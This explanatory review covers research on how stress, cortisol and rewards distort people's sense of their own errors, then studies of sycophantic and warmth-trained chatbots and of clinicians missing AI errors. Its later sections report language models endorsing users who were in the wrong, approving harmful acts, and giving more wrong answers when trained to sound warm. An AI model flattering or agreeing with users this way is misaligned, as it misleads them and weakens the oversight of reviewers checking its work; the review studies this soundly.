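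Suppose the benefits reviewer who gets 17 of 200 cases wrong rechecks the 40 she felt least sure about. On a simple bell-curve model, she would find about 9 of her mistakes if her score were 0.78 and about 7 if it were 0.68. If she picked 40 cases at random, she would find 3 or 4. So the high-cortisol group's doubts were less useful for finding mistakes, but still better than picking cases at random.

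Participants also rated their anxiety before and after the task. Their anxiety rose by a similar amount in all three groups, so the ratings wouldn't have identified the people whose self-knowledge was poorest. Nobody asked participants whether stress had affected their judgement, so the experiment measured whether they noticed their anxiety and their errors, but not whether they linked the two.

The study also doesn't establish whether acute stress caused the poor self-monitoring. The researchers chose people by their cortisol response a year earlier, and people who react strongly to stress might monitor themselves poorly even when calm. Reyes and colleagues think acute stress is the more likely cause because the groups had similar levels of general anxiety and the high-cortisol group's heart rate was more variable during the first half of the task, which they interpret as a sign of stress.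 With nine people in each group, this evidence is suggestive at best.

Reyes, Vivanco-Carlevari and colleagues (2020) later tested cortisol directly in *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress*. They gave 22 men 20 mg of hydrocortisone and 24 men a placebo. The men then did a similar visual task in five blocks of 60 trials, with a staircase that kept adjusting the difficulty. In the first three blocks, the hydrocortisone group had lower metacognitive efficiency, meaning that their confidence was a worse guide to which answers were right. The groups' average confidence didn't differ.

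They didn't perform worse on the task, and in the second block they were better at telling the displays apart. This complicates the result slightly, because efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′, so it can fall when performance improves. But the difference in efficiency remained when the researchers controlled for performance, and it also appeared in the first and third blocks, where performance was similar.

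The hydrocortisone group didn't report feeling more stressed either. If the result is right, a manager can't rely on asking staff whether they feel stressed, because someone could honestly say no while their ability to notice their own mistakes was impaired. Outside the laboratory, a rise in cortisol usually follows something unpleasant that the person has noticed. But the feeling can fade before cortisol falls, as it did in Doroc and colleagues' experiment, so a reviewer might be most likely to misjudge her own state when she believes she has got over a bad meeting.

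The timing of the questionnaires weakens this conclusion. The men rated their feelings before taking the pill, half an hour later as the task began, and half an hour after it ended, but not during the blocks in which their self-knowledge was worse. They may have felt something then, though the researchers point out that people in earlier studies didn't notice the same dose.

A cortisol test wouldn't have shown who was impaired either, because cortisol was still high in the last two blocks, when the difference in efficiency had disappeared. Reyes and colleagues suggest that cortisol's slower effects on the brain may be beneficial, but they say the time course is unexplained. They also cite an experiment in which propranolol, a drug that blocks noradrenaline, improved metacognition, so cortisol may not be the only stress hormone involved. The experimenter who gave out the pills knew which were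 real but didn't know the hypothesis.

Real stress produced a less clear result in *Hot metacognition* (Smith, Bisby and colleagues, 2024). The 27 participants, all assigned female at birth, looked at pairs of pictures and later said which pictures they had seen before and how sure they were. They did this at home and again in a clinic, where they first spent 12 minutes alternating between holding a hand in ice water and doing mental arithmetic for an assessor who criticised them. On average, memory, confidence and metacognitive efficiency did not change.

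But participants who rated the procedure as worse overall, on a score combining stress, pain and unpleasantness, had lower metacognitive efficiency afterwards. When the researchers analysed the three ratings separately, only unpleasantness was clearly related to efficiency. How unpleasant people found the procedure therefore gave some indication of how well they knew their own errors, but their stress rating was a poor indicator.

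The design makes both results hard to interpret. No comparison group repeated the memory test without stress, so practice could have hidden a decline. The link with unpleasantness might also arise because people who are poor at judging their own performance find such procedures more upsetting. In a second experiment, 36 people with intrusive memories of a stressful or traumatic event had about the same metacognitive efficiency as 44 people without them. This suggests that any effect of stress doesn't become a lasting trait, at least for this kind of memory task.

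The experiments make it plausible that stress weakens people's sense of which decisions are wrong, but they don't show that it usually does. The two positive results come from overlapping teams using nearly the same visual task. Average confidence stayed the same in all three experiments, so a stressed person wouldn't feel generally doubtful and would have no obvious reason to recheck her work.

### Rewards change how sure people feel

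Money can affect confidence by giving people a reason to judge carefully and by making the situation more pleasant or unpleasant. A bonus does both, so an experiment that only compared a large bonus with a small one couldn't separate the two effects.

*Two sides of the same coin*, by Lebreton, Langdon and others, tested how monetary incentives affect confidence, using losses as well as gains (University of Amsterdam, *Monetary incentives influence confidence judgements*, 2018). In each trial, participants judged which of two striped patches had the stronger contrast. They saw what was at stake only after choosing, so the stake couldn't affect whether they were right. They then rated their confidence from 50% to 100%.

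| | Could lose €1 | Nothing at stake | Could win €1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the stake | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sign and size together | −1 | 0 | +1 |

If people simply try harder when money is involved, a possible gain and a possible loss should have the same effect, as in the first row. If the prospect of something pleasant makes people feel more certain, confidence should rise steadily from left to right, as in the second row.

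The payment rule gave participants the best chance of a good outcome if they reported their confidence honestly. After each rating, the computer drew a random number between 50 and 100. If the number was below the participant's stated confidence, the money depended on whether her answer was right. If it was above, she played a lottery with that percentage chance of a good outcome. Suppose she thought she had a 70% chance of being right but claimed 90%. If the computer drew 80, she would keep her 70% chance and miss a lottery with an 80% chance. If she understated her confidence, she could end up with a lottery that was worse than relying on her own answer.

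In the first experiment, which had 24 participants, metacognitive sensitivity was better when people could win or lose €1 than when nothing was at stake. But confidence was also about two percentage points higher with no stake than with a possible loss, and about two points higher again with a possible gain. Since people were overconfident on average, a possible gain made their confidence less accurate overall and a possible loss made it more accurate. The shift in confidence was about the same whether the visual evidence was strong or weak.

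Three further experiments confirmed the shift in confidence, but the improvement in sensitivity was less reliable. It appeared when the researchers paid people for accurate confidence ratings, but not when they paid for correct choices. The improvement also didn't grow detectably when stakes rose from 10 cents to €1 or €2. Having something at stake may help people judge their own accuracy, but there is little sign that larger stakes help more.

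These results are discouraging for oversight because few offices pay staff for knowing when they might be wrong. If the results carry over, paying staff for correct decisions would cause the same unhelpful shift in confidence without making them better at recognizing when they might be wrong.

Similar shifts appear when people learn from experience. In *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* (Lebreton, Bacily and colleagues, 2019), participants repeatedly chose between two symbols, learning by trial and error which was better. With some pairs they were trying to win money, and with others to avoid losing it. In the second of two experiments, each with 18 people, they learned equally well in both cases but were 85% confident when seeking gains and 77% confident when avoiding losses. They had a financial incentive to rate their confidence accurately, so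 they were passing up money by letting the prospect of gain or loss affect their ratings.

*Robust valence-induced biases on motor response and confidence in human reinforcement learning* (Ting, Palminteri and colleagues, 2020) added four versions of the experiment to the earlier two, for a total of 108 participants. In all six, people were equally accurate with gains and losses but 4 to 9 percentage points less confident with losses. People also tended to respond more slowly when they could lose money, so they may have noticed their hesitation and taken it as a sign of doubt. To test this, the researchers delayed telling participants which key selected which symbol. In one version this removed the difference in speed, but confidence was still about 7 points lower for losses.

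The final version gave people one second to choose instead of three. The gap between gains and losses remained, and a rough comparison with the second version suggests that hurrying also left people more overconfident:

| | Three seconds to choose | One second to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 77% | 64% |
| Average confidence | 81% | 73% |
| Overconfidence | 4 points | 9 points |

Different people took part in the two versions, and Ting and colleagues didn't design them to test this. Still, the result fits the concern that people under time pressure may know they are doing worse but underestimate how much worse.

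Seeing the result of the option they had not chosen seemed to make people less overconfident. In Lebreton and colleagues' second experiment, people seeking gains were overconfident by 14 points when they saw only the result of the symbol they had chosen, and by about 3 points when they also saw what the other symbol would have earned. But a benefits reviewer rarely learns what would have happened if she had rejected a recommendation that she approved.

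Hoven, Brunner and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, studied 32 people doing the patch task and analysed brain scans from 30 of them. They focused on a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, where activity tracks both how valuable something is and how confident a person feels. Activity there followed confidence closely when people could win points, but this relationship broke down when they could lose points or had nothing at stake.

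Confidence shifted by only about 1.6 percentage points between a possible loss and a possible gain, and metacognitive sensitivity didn't change. The scans show that reward and confidence interact in a brain region that processes both, which makes the bias more believable. They don't show whether the disrupted signal caused the bias or whether anyone was aware of it.

Two studies from 2025 suggest that the effect of gains is easier to reproduce than the effect of losses. In *Time is Confidence*, Taghizadeh Sarabi and Zimmermann (2025) asked 24 people to judge whether a circle stayed on the screen for longer or shorter than a reference. Their median confidence in correct answers was 4.5 out of 7 when they could win 50 cents, 4.3 when they could lose money and 4.1 when nothing was at stake. Confidence when they could lose money was not significantly different from confidence when they could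 win it, and was if anything higher than with no stake.

In *Reducing cheap talk?* (Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf, 2025), people studied 60 words and predicted how likely they were to remember each one. Everyone earned money for the words they later recalled. Half could also gain or lose up to 5 cents on each prediction, depending on its accuracy. The two experiments had 128 and 129 participants, much larger samples than in most of this research.

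| | Experiment 1: no pay for accurate predictions | Experiment 1: paid | Experiment 2: no pay for accurate predictions | Experiment 2: paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 38% | 50% | 44% | 53% |
| Overconfidence | under 1 point | 14 points | 1 point | 9 points |

Paying people to predict accurately which words they would remember made their predictions less accurate overall, because they became more optimistic without remembering more. In the first experiment, they got better at distinguishing the words they would remember from those they would forget, but the improvement wasn't significant in the second. The payment rule was flawed because it rewarded extreme predictions. But people remembered fewer than half of the words, so anyone exploiting the rule would have had at least as much reason to make very low predictions as very high ones.

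A chance to earn money can make people feel more certain. One explanation, known as affect-as-information, is that people use their current feelings as evidence, so they mistake some of the pleasure of a possible reward for a sense of being right. Bröder and colleagues cite an experiment by Meloy and others in which incentives improved people's mood, and the better mood helped to explain their increased overconfidence. But most of the studies described here measured confidence and not mood, so they show that people's sense of their own errors was distorted, but not what they felt.

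The pattern also has exceptions. *The effect of incentives on intertemporal choice* reports slightly lower confidence for gains (4.94) than for losses (5.09). Intertemporal choices are between outcomes at different times, such as a smaller payment now and a larger one later. These choices usually depend on preference and have no right answer, so confidence in them may mean something different.

The harm would depend on how a reviewer used her confidence. If she rechecked every decision she was less than 80% sure about, a reward that raised her confidence in every decision by four points would lead her to recheck fewer. If she always rechecked her 20 least certain decisions, the same rise would not change which ones she rechecked, because their order would stay the same. The loss of sensitivity seen with hydrocortisone would be harmful under either rule, because her confidence would be a poorer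 guide to which decisions were wrong.

### Can people name the cause?

Participants in these experiments on stress or reward were not asked to explain why their confidence had changed, so the evidence on whether people can do this comes from other areas of psychology.

People tend to think that biases affect others more than themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, found this when people compared themselves with the average American, with classmates or with other airport travellers. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves as better than average read about how that bias could have affected them. They still tended to insist that their ratings were accurate and objective.

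People struggle to detect their own bias partly because they look for it by examining their thoughts. A reviewer who asks herself whether the piece rate swayed her will remember reading the summary and finding it plausible. She won't remember being swayed, because the piece rate may have affected how plausible the summary seemed.

*Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) presents a questionnaire that measures how strongly people tend to see themselves as less biased than others. Scores were distinct from intelligence and general decision-making ability, so hiring clever reviewers wouldn't avoid the problem. People with a larger blind spot also gave less weight to other people's advice and benefited less from training to reduce a different bias. These findings concern people's beliefs about their biases in general, so they don't show whether someone could tell when stress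 or reward was distorting a particular judgement.

Older research suggests that people can discount a feeling if something draws their attention to its source. In one experiment in *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being* (1983), Schwarz and Clore had interviewers telephone people on sunny or rainy days and ask how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported less satisfaction on rainy days, but not when the interviewer first drew their attention to the weather. They seem to have treated their gloom as information about their lives unless they had a better explanation for it. People in a good mood didn't make a similar correction.

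That asymmetry would matter for rewards, because a person who feels good has less reason to ask why. However, later research casts doubt on how much mood affects such judgements. *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (Lucas and Lawless, 2013) analysed answers from more than a million Americans and found that daily weather had almost no relationship with life satisfaction. *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being* (Yap and colleagues, 2017) reported nine tests of whether mood changes these judgements, and the effects were generally small. People may still be able to discount a feeling once they know its source, but if the feeling barely changes the judgement, there is little to discount, and the original experiments are weak evidence that a reminder would help.

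Some people may be better than others at identifying what caused their feelings. Yip and Côté (2013), in *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker*, studied emotion-understanding ability, which includes this skill. They made some participants anxious about something unrelated to a risky choice they then faced. The anxiety reduced risk-taking more among people with low emotion-understanding ability than among those with high ability. In a second experiment, this difference disappeared when the researchers told participants where their anxiety came from.

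This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing the link between a feeling and a distorted decision. It suggests that some people don't make the link by themselves but can use it when someone points it out, which may be useful at work. But the researchers knew the source of the feeling because they had created it. A manager usually doesn't know the source, and a reviewer who wrongly blamed the backlog for her unease would dismiss a useful warning. The decisions also concerned risk, so the experiments can't show whether people who understand their emotions are better at finding factual mistakes.

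Sleep loss is a well-studied case of people misjudging their own condition, although it isn't an emotion. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), Van Dongen and colleagues allowed healthy adults four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, while another group went without sleep for three nights. With four or six hours, people's performance on tests of attention and thinking kept getting worse. By the end, it had declined as much as that of people who had gone one or two nights without sleep, yet their ratings of sleepiness had risen only slightly after the first few days.

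Those participants noticed that they were tired, but they seem to have missed how far their performance had fallen, perhaps because they had got used to feeling that way. If chronic stress works similarly, a reviewer who has had a backlog for months might compare today with last week, find no difference and conclude that she is fine. This is only an analogy, since the stress experiments described above lasted a few hours at most.

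### How much of this applies to AI review?

The participants in these experiments mostly judged choices they had made themselves, while a reviewer often judges a recommendation that an AI system has already produced. Salem-Garcia, Massoni and Lebreton (2024), in *Monetary incentives bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice*, report that money has a weaker effect when people haven't made a choice. *Deciphering the effects of incentive motivation on probabilistic judgments* also compares confidence in one's own decisions with beliefs about a possibility that came from elsewhere. In its four experiments, incentives consistently biased people's reports. A reviewer who only inspects an AI's recommendation might therefore be less prone to the bias than one who first reaches her own verdict. However, approving a recommendation is itself a choice, so it isn't clear which case she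 resembles more.

The payments differ too, because the benefits reviewer earns her fee whether or not she is right. The money might still put her in a better mood and make her more confident, or its effect might wear off because she expects it for every case. None of these experiments tested a payment like that.

The reviewer has an important advantage over the participants because she can reopen the bank statement. They glimpsed two displays for a fifth of a second each and couldn't look again, so their confidence was the only clue to their mistakes. Poor self-knowledge would do her little harm if she checked every file against the evidence, but it becomes harmful when she has time to recheck only some of them and uses her confidence to choose which.

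The AI's advice may also change her confidence, whether or not she is stressed. None of the core experiments on stress, cortisol or incentives included an AI adviser, so they can't show whether the two influences add up or whether good advice would make up for poorer self-monitoring. They mainly used perceptual and memory tasks, with small groups of students or other healthy volunteers. Someone who can judge their own accuracy in one task may not be able to in another. Reyes and colleagues cite research in which people with damage to the front of the brain were worse at judging their accuracy in a visual task but not in a memory task.

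An office would struggle to measure this problem in its own reviewers. Participants in the 2015 stress experiment made about 54 errors each in 320 trials, enough to compare their confidence on right and wrong answers. A reviewer who gets 8.5% of her cases wrong would need to handle about 640 to make that many errors. Someone else would have to establish the right answer in each case, and she would have to record her confidence every time, both under pressure and without it.

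## Does the AI's praise or warmth distort judgement, and do users notice?

Unlike a bonus from an employer, praise can come from the AI itself, in the same message as its advice. Suppose the benefits reviewer asks a chatbot about a claim and adds that she thinks the claimant earns too much. The chatbot replies that she has a sharp eye and is right to refuse. The compliment is a small reward that she receives while she is still deciding.

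Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean an AI system's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. Unlike the experiments on money and confidence, those on sycophancy involve AI advice. But most of them concern personal quarrels and political opinions, so applying their results to someone who reviews an AI's output requires extrapolation.

### Praise and evidence arrive together

The chatbot's reply could make the reviewer more confident in two ways. She might enjoy the compliment and mistake the pleasure for a sense of being right. Or she might feel nothing in particular and count the chatbot's agreement as evidence. If she then wrongly refuses the claim, the error is affect-driven only in the first case.

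Agreement is good evidence only if the AI would probably have disagreed with her had she been wrong:

odds that she is right, after the AI agrees = odds before × (chance it agrees if she is right ÷ chance it agrees if she is wrong)

Suppose a user is 80% sure she is right about something. If a chatbot agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 20% of the time when she is wrong, its agreement should make her 95% sure. If a sycophantic chatbot agrees 95% of the time when she is right and 85% of the time when she is wrong, its agreement should make her only 82% sure. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that will probably say yes to someone who asks whether films are getting longer, and also to someone who asks whether they are getting shorter.

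A reviewer who mistook the sycophantic chatbot for an honest one would be 95% sure when she should be 82% sure, whether or not she felt flattered. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a modelling study in which a sycophantic AI could gradually lead simulated users to great confidence in a false idea, even though they updated their beliefs perfectly rationally. Although this result comes from a model, it shows why overconfidence after flattery doesn't prove that the pleasure of being flattered caused it.

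To isolate the effect of praise, an experimenter would have to change only the compliments and keep the AI's verdict and arguments the same. The main experiments mostly change all three at once.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 language models about 3,000 requests for personal advice and compared the replies with advice from people. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts where the community had decided the poster was in the wrong. A third set contained over 6,000 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

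The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. On the general advice questions, the paper puts their endorsement rate 48% above the human rate. This gap is in percentage points, so reading it as a ratio understates the difference. An earlier version, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gives rates for each model that average 87%, compared with 39% for people, which means the models endorsed users more than twice as often.

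Those rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. Depending on the model, 57% to 86% of replies to the advice questions did neither, and the researchers left these out because human raters couldn't reliably agree on how to classify them. When all replies are counted, nine of the 11 models still explicitly approved more often than people did. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

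### What an approving chatbot does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable.

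The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on seven-point scales, after approval than after criticism.

| | Imagined quarrel, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, varied source (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

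The replies changed how participants rated themselves and also what they wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

These effects are large for a single exchange, but they compare approval with condemnation. There was no neutral chatbot, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as mild approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the one-point gap in the live chat came from approval raising people's opinion of themselves and how much from criticism lowering it. It also wasn't established who was at fault in those conflicts, and a chatbot that condemns everyone will sometimes be wrong too. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of distorted judgement, because the forum's verdict gives a standard and the approving reply moved people away from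 it.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied political opinions instead, in three experiments with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models. Their control conditions help with the missing baseline. According to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, people who talked to a validating chatbot became more extreme and more certain than people in the control conditions, while a disagreeable chatbot didn't make people less extreme. If so, approval changes people's views by itself, and the difference between the two chatbots isn't just an effect of criticism.

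People who talked to the validating chatbots also rated themselves higher on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. This may be the best sign in either project that flattery itself has an effect, because a chatbot can supply good arguments about a political topic, but a short political discussion gives people little evidence about their own empathy. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* adds that people enjoyed the conversations because of the validation. The paper had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost's article appeared.

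The arguments in the replies probably explain much of the rest. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Someone who hears only one side of a quarrel has less reason to apologise, however calm they are. Similarly, a chatbot could mislead the benefits reviewer by listing three reasons to refuse the claim and leaving out the bank statement, even if she found its compliments annoying.

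### Do people see it happening?

Participants in the live chat wrote a few sentences about their impression of the chatbot. Those who talked to the approving chatbot described it as objective, fair or free from bias about as often as those who talked to the critical one. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) presents this as a sign that users can't tell when an AI is being too agreeable.

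The result is weaker than that because each person met only one chatbot and could not compare the two. People may also have left suspicions out of their short written comments. Both chatbots had instructions to reach a fixed verdict whatever the participant told them, so neither was objective. The comments do suggest that some people failed to notice that the verdict was fixed, whichever direction it went.

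Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, says in Stanford University's article that users know chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery is making them more self-centred and more dogmatic. Similarly, people can know they are stressed without knowing how stress has affected their decision. Jurafsky's claim is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it directly. Participants rated the reply's quality, their trust in the AI and how right they had been, but not how far the chatbot had changed their minds.

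In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI, though an AI had written all of the replies. When people believed an AI had written the reply, they rated its quality about 0.6 points lower and its moral trustworthiness about 1.1 points lower, but it swayed their judgement just as much. A reviewer who sincerely tells her manager that she is sceptical of the chatbot's opinions may still be swayed by them.

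People who thought the adviser was more objective were also swayed more by its approval. Chatbots seldom tell users outright that they are right and tend to express approval in neutral, academic-sounding language, which may help explain why users see it as impartial.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) followed people's judgement over hundreds of decisions. Participants saw a group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sad, but the first participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on those answers, and it exaggerated the slight bias, classifying 65% of new groups as sad.

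New participants then did the task with advice from this model. On each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the model's answer, and could then change theirs. They changed it on about a third of the trials where the model's answer differed from theirs. More importantly, their first answers also changed, even though they gave these before seeing the model's answer for that group of faces. They had answered "sad" about 50% of the time when working alone. With the model, this rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last.

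Glickman and Sharot found no comparable increase in bias when participants knew the advice came from other people. When the researchers presented the model's answers as another person's, participants became more biased, but less so than when they knew the adviser was an AI. The researchers report that, across experiments with 1,401 people, participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them, and that this made them more susceptible to its influence.

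The model in that experiment didn't flatter anyone, and learning from it was arguably reasonable, since people had grounds to think it was better at the task than they were. Accurate models improved people's judgement in the same way. But the drift is a problem for anyone who hopes to notice an AI's influence by comparing their first impression with its advice, because after a few hundred cases that impression may already contain the AI's bias.

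### Warm wording and wrong answers

A chatbot can be friendly without agreeing. In the first of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, each reply was written in both a neutral tone and the tone of a close friend ("Hey there"). The friendly tone made no significant difference to how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. In the earlier version of the paper, the estimated effect of tone on perceived rightness was less than 0.2 points, compared with about two points for the verdict.

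This experiment bears on whether people accept wrong answers more readily when the wording is kind. The approving replies were wrong by the forum's standard, and people believed them about equally whether the tone was friendly or neutral. Of these experiments, it comes closest to changing only how pleasant the replies are to read, and it suggests that people respond mostly to the content. But even the neutral replies contained some praise, such as telling one participant that he had been thoughtful. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of a friendly tone but leaves open the effect of compliments.

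Warmth seems to harm the AI's accuracy more than the reader's judgement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the AI's side of real conversations to sound more caring while keeping the same content, then trained five language models further on the rewritten conversations. They asked the original and the warm models questions with checkable answers, on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

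| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the AI | 5.2 |
| The question and a wrong belief about the answer | 11 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task, so an average increase of 7.4 points is substantial. The paper's abstract gives a much larger increase of 10 to 30 points. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so an organisation that relied on such tests might miss the problem.

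This means an overseer has more errors to catch. Suppose a chatbot is wrong in 20 of 200 cases, and a warmer version's error rate is 7.4 percentage points higher, which adds about 15 wrong answers. If the benefits reviewer catches 60% of errors with either version, she will miss 14 with the warmer one instead of 8, even though her judgement is no worse.

A reviewer who tells a warm chatbot that she is feeling low might also get worse advice than a colleague who asks the same question without mentioning her mood. Expressing anger or happiness made no significant difference, and the researchers didn't test messages about stress or a backlog. Mentioning a wrong belief made both the original and the warm models less accurate, which is a reason for the reviewer to write down her own view of a claim where the AI can't read it.

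Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth was the cause. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and the resulting error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals'. Warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. In the paper's earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they used written instructions to make two ordinary models warm, without further training. Accuracy again fell, though by less and not as consistently. When the user stated a wrong belief, error rates rose by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for the other.

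These tests had no human users, so they can't show whether anyone would have spotted the additional errors. The models are also older, and companies may since have found ways to train for warmth that do less damage.

### What warmth might be good for

The argument for a warm AI is that people may tell it more and work with it for longer. An overseer who feels comfortable with a system might admit what she doesn't understand, or ask a follow-up question about a case she would otherwise have approved.

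Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that people already disclose more to AI systems than to other people, but this doesn't show whether they disclose more to a warm AI than to a neutral one. Disclosure could also lead to worse answers, since the warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests became less accurate when users disclosed sadness.

Participants said they were 13% more likely to use the approving AI again than the critical one, both in the live chat and in the experiment that varied tone. A friendly tone alone didn't reliably make them more likely to return. The increase from flattery came with lower accuracy by the forum's standard, so it hardly benefits an office that wants correct decisions.

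Weak evidence suggests that combining criticism with warmth may work better. In the earlier version of Cheng and colleagues' paper, people who read criticism in a friendly tone rated the AI about 0.4 points higher on moral trustworthiness than people who read it in a neutral tone, and they accepted the criticism just as well. The difference in ratings was no longer significant once the published version corrected for multiple comparisons. In the live chat, both chatbots had instructions to be polite, respectful and empathic, and the critical one still left people less sure that they had been right. Politeness evidently doesn't stop an AI from disagreeing effectively, but it is unproven that politeness makes an overseer disclose more, persist longer or catch more errors.

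### Do AI tools reward people as gambling does?

People sometimes compare chatbots and coding agents, which write and run software on request, to slot machines. Slot machines pay out unpredictably, and psychologists have long known that unpredictable rewards make a habit hard to break. A programmer using a coding agent might get a working program on the first request, then three failures, then another success. On this view, the next success always seems one attempt away, so she keeps asking the agent to try again when she should be reading the code.

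Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, likens AI sycophancy to social media in a report carried by the radio station WYSU (2026), because both create "addictive, personalized feedback loops". He offers this as an analogy rather than a measurement, and the experiments on sycophancy don't test for addiction either. Cheng and colleagues asked people once, after a single session, whether they would use the AI again, and stated intentions can't show a compulsion to return. They also don't show how well people oversee an AI, since someone could use a coding agent all day and still check its work carefully.

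The comparison with gambling is therefore still an analogy when applied to error detection. To test it, researchers could give two groups coding agents that succeed equally often, one in a predictable pattern and the other at random, and hide the same known mistakes in programs that appear to work. If the random group caught fewer mistakes, that would support the gambling account, but only if the researchers could rule out another explanation. People can learn when to check an agent that fails in a predictable pattern, and that would help them catch errors even if unpredictable success weren't exciting.

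## How often do people catch the AI's errors?

Researchers usually measure how well people oversee an AI by deciding in advance which of its outputs will be wrong, then counting how many of those errors people reject or correct. The resulting percentage means little unless it is compared with how people do without the AI. Catching 40% would be impressive if people working alone found only 20% of the same mistakes, but alarming if they found 80%. The AI's error rate also matters, because people have more reason to check an AI that is often wrong.

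The studies in this section examine AI-assisted work, although in several experiments the researchers wrote or altered the advice themselves. The studies show how often people miss errors in fairly ordinary conditions. Because none of them varied stress or pay, they don't show how many of those misses were caused by stress or reward.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Some of the lowest figures come from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10, which gave the system some credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

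| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misrated over half of the mammograms.

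These figures measure how often radiologists chose the correct BI-RADS category, which isn't quite how often they caught the AI's errors. A radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category counted as a failure. The comparison is also with the same radiologists when they had correct suggestions, which presumably helped them. The fall from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists therefore probably overstates how much wrong advice reduced their accuracy compared with working alone.

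If inexperience is the problem, training might help. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

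Assessors who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given correct advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

Those averages cover all six cases, including three in which neither group saw an inserted error. If the whole difference in leading diagnoses came from the other three cases, the second group got about 62% of those diagnoses right. But this isn't the rate at which physicians caught errors, because some of the correct diagnoses must have come from physicians who never looked at the wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

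Wrong advice still affected the physicians in this trial after 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because all of them had taken it.

Zwaan and colleagues replied that any wrong information would have this effect. This is a good objection, because Qazi and colleagues compared wrong advice with correct advice, and the same errors in a textbook might have done as much harm. To show that people are especially bad at catching an AI's mistakes, an experiment has to give people the same mistakes from an AI and from another source.

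### The same mistake from a colleague

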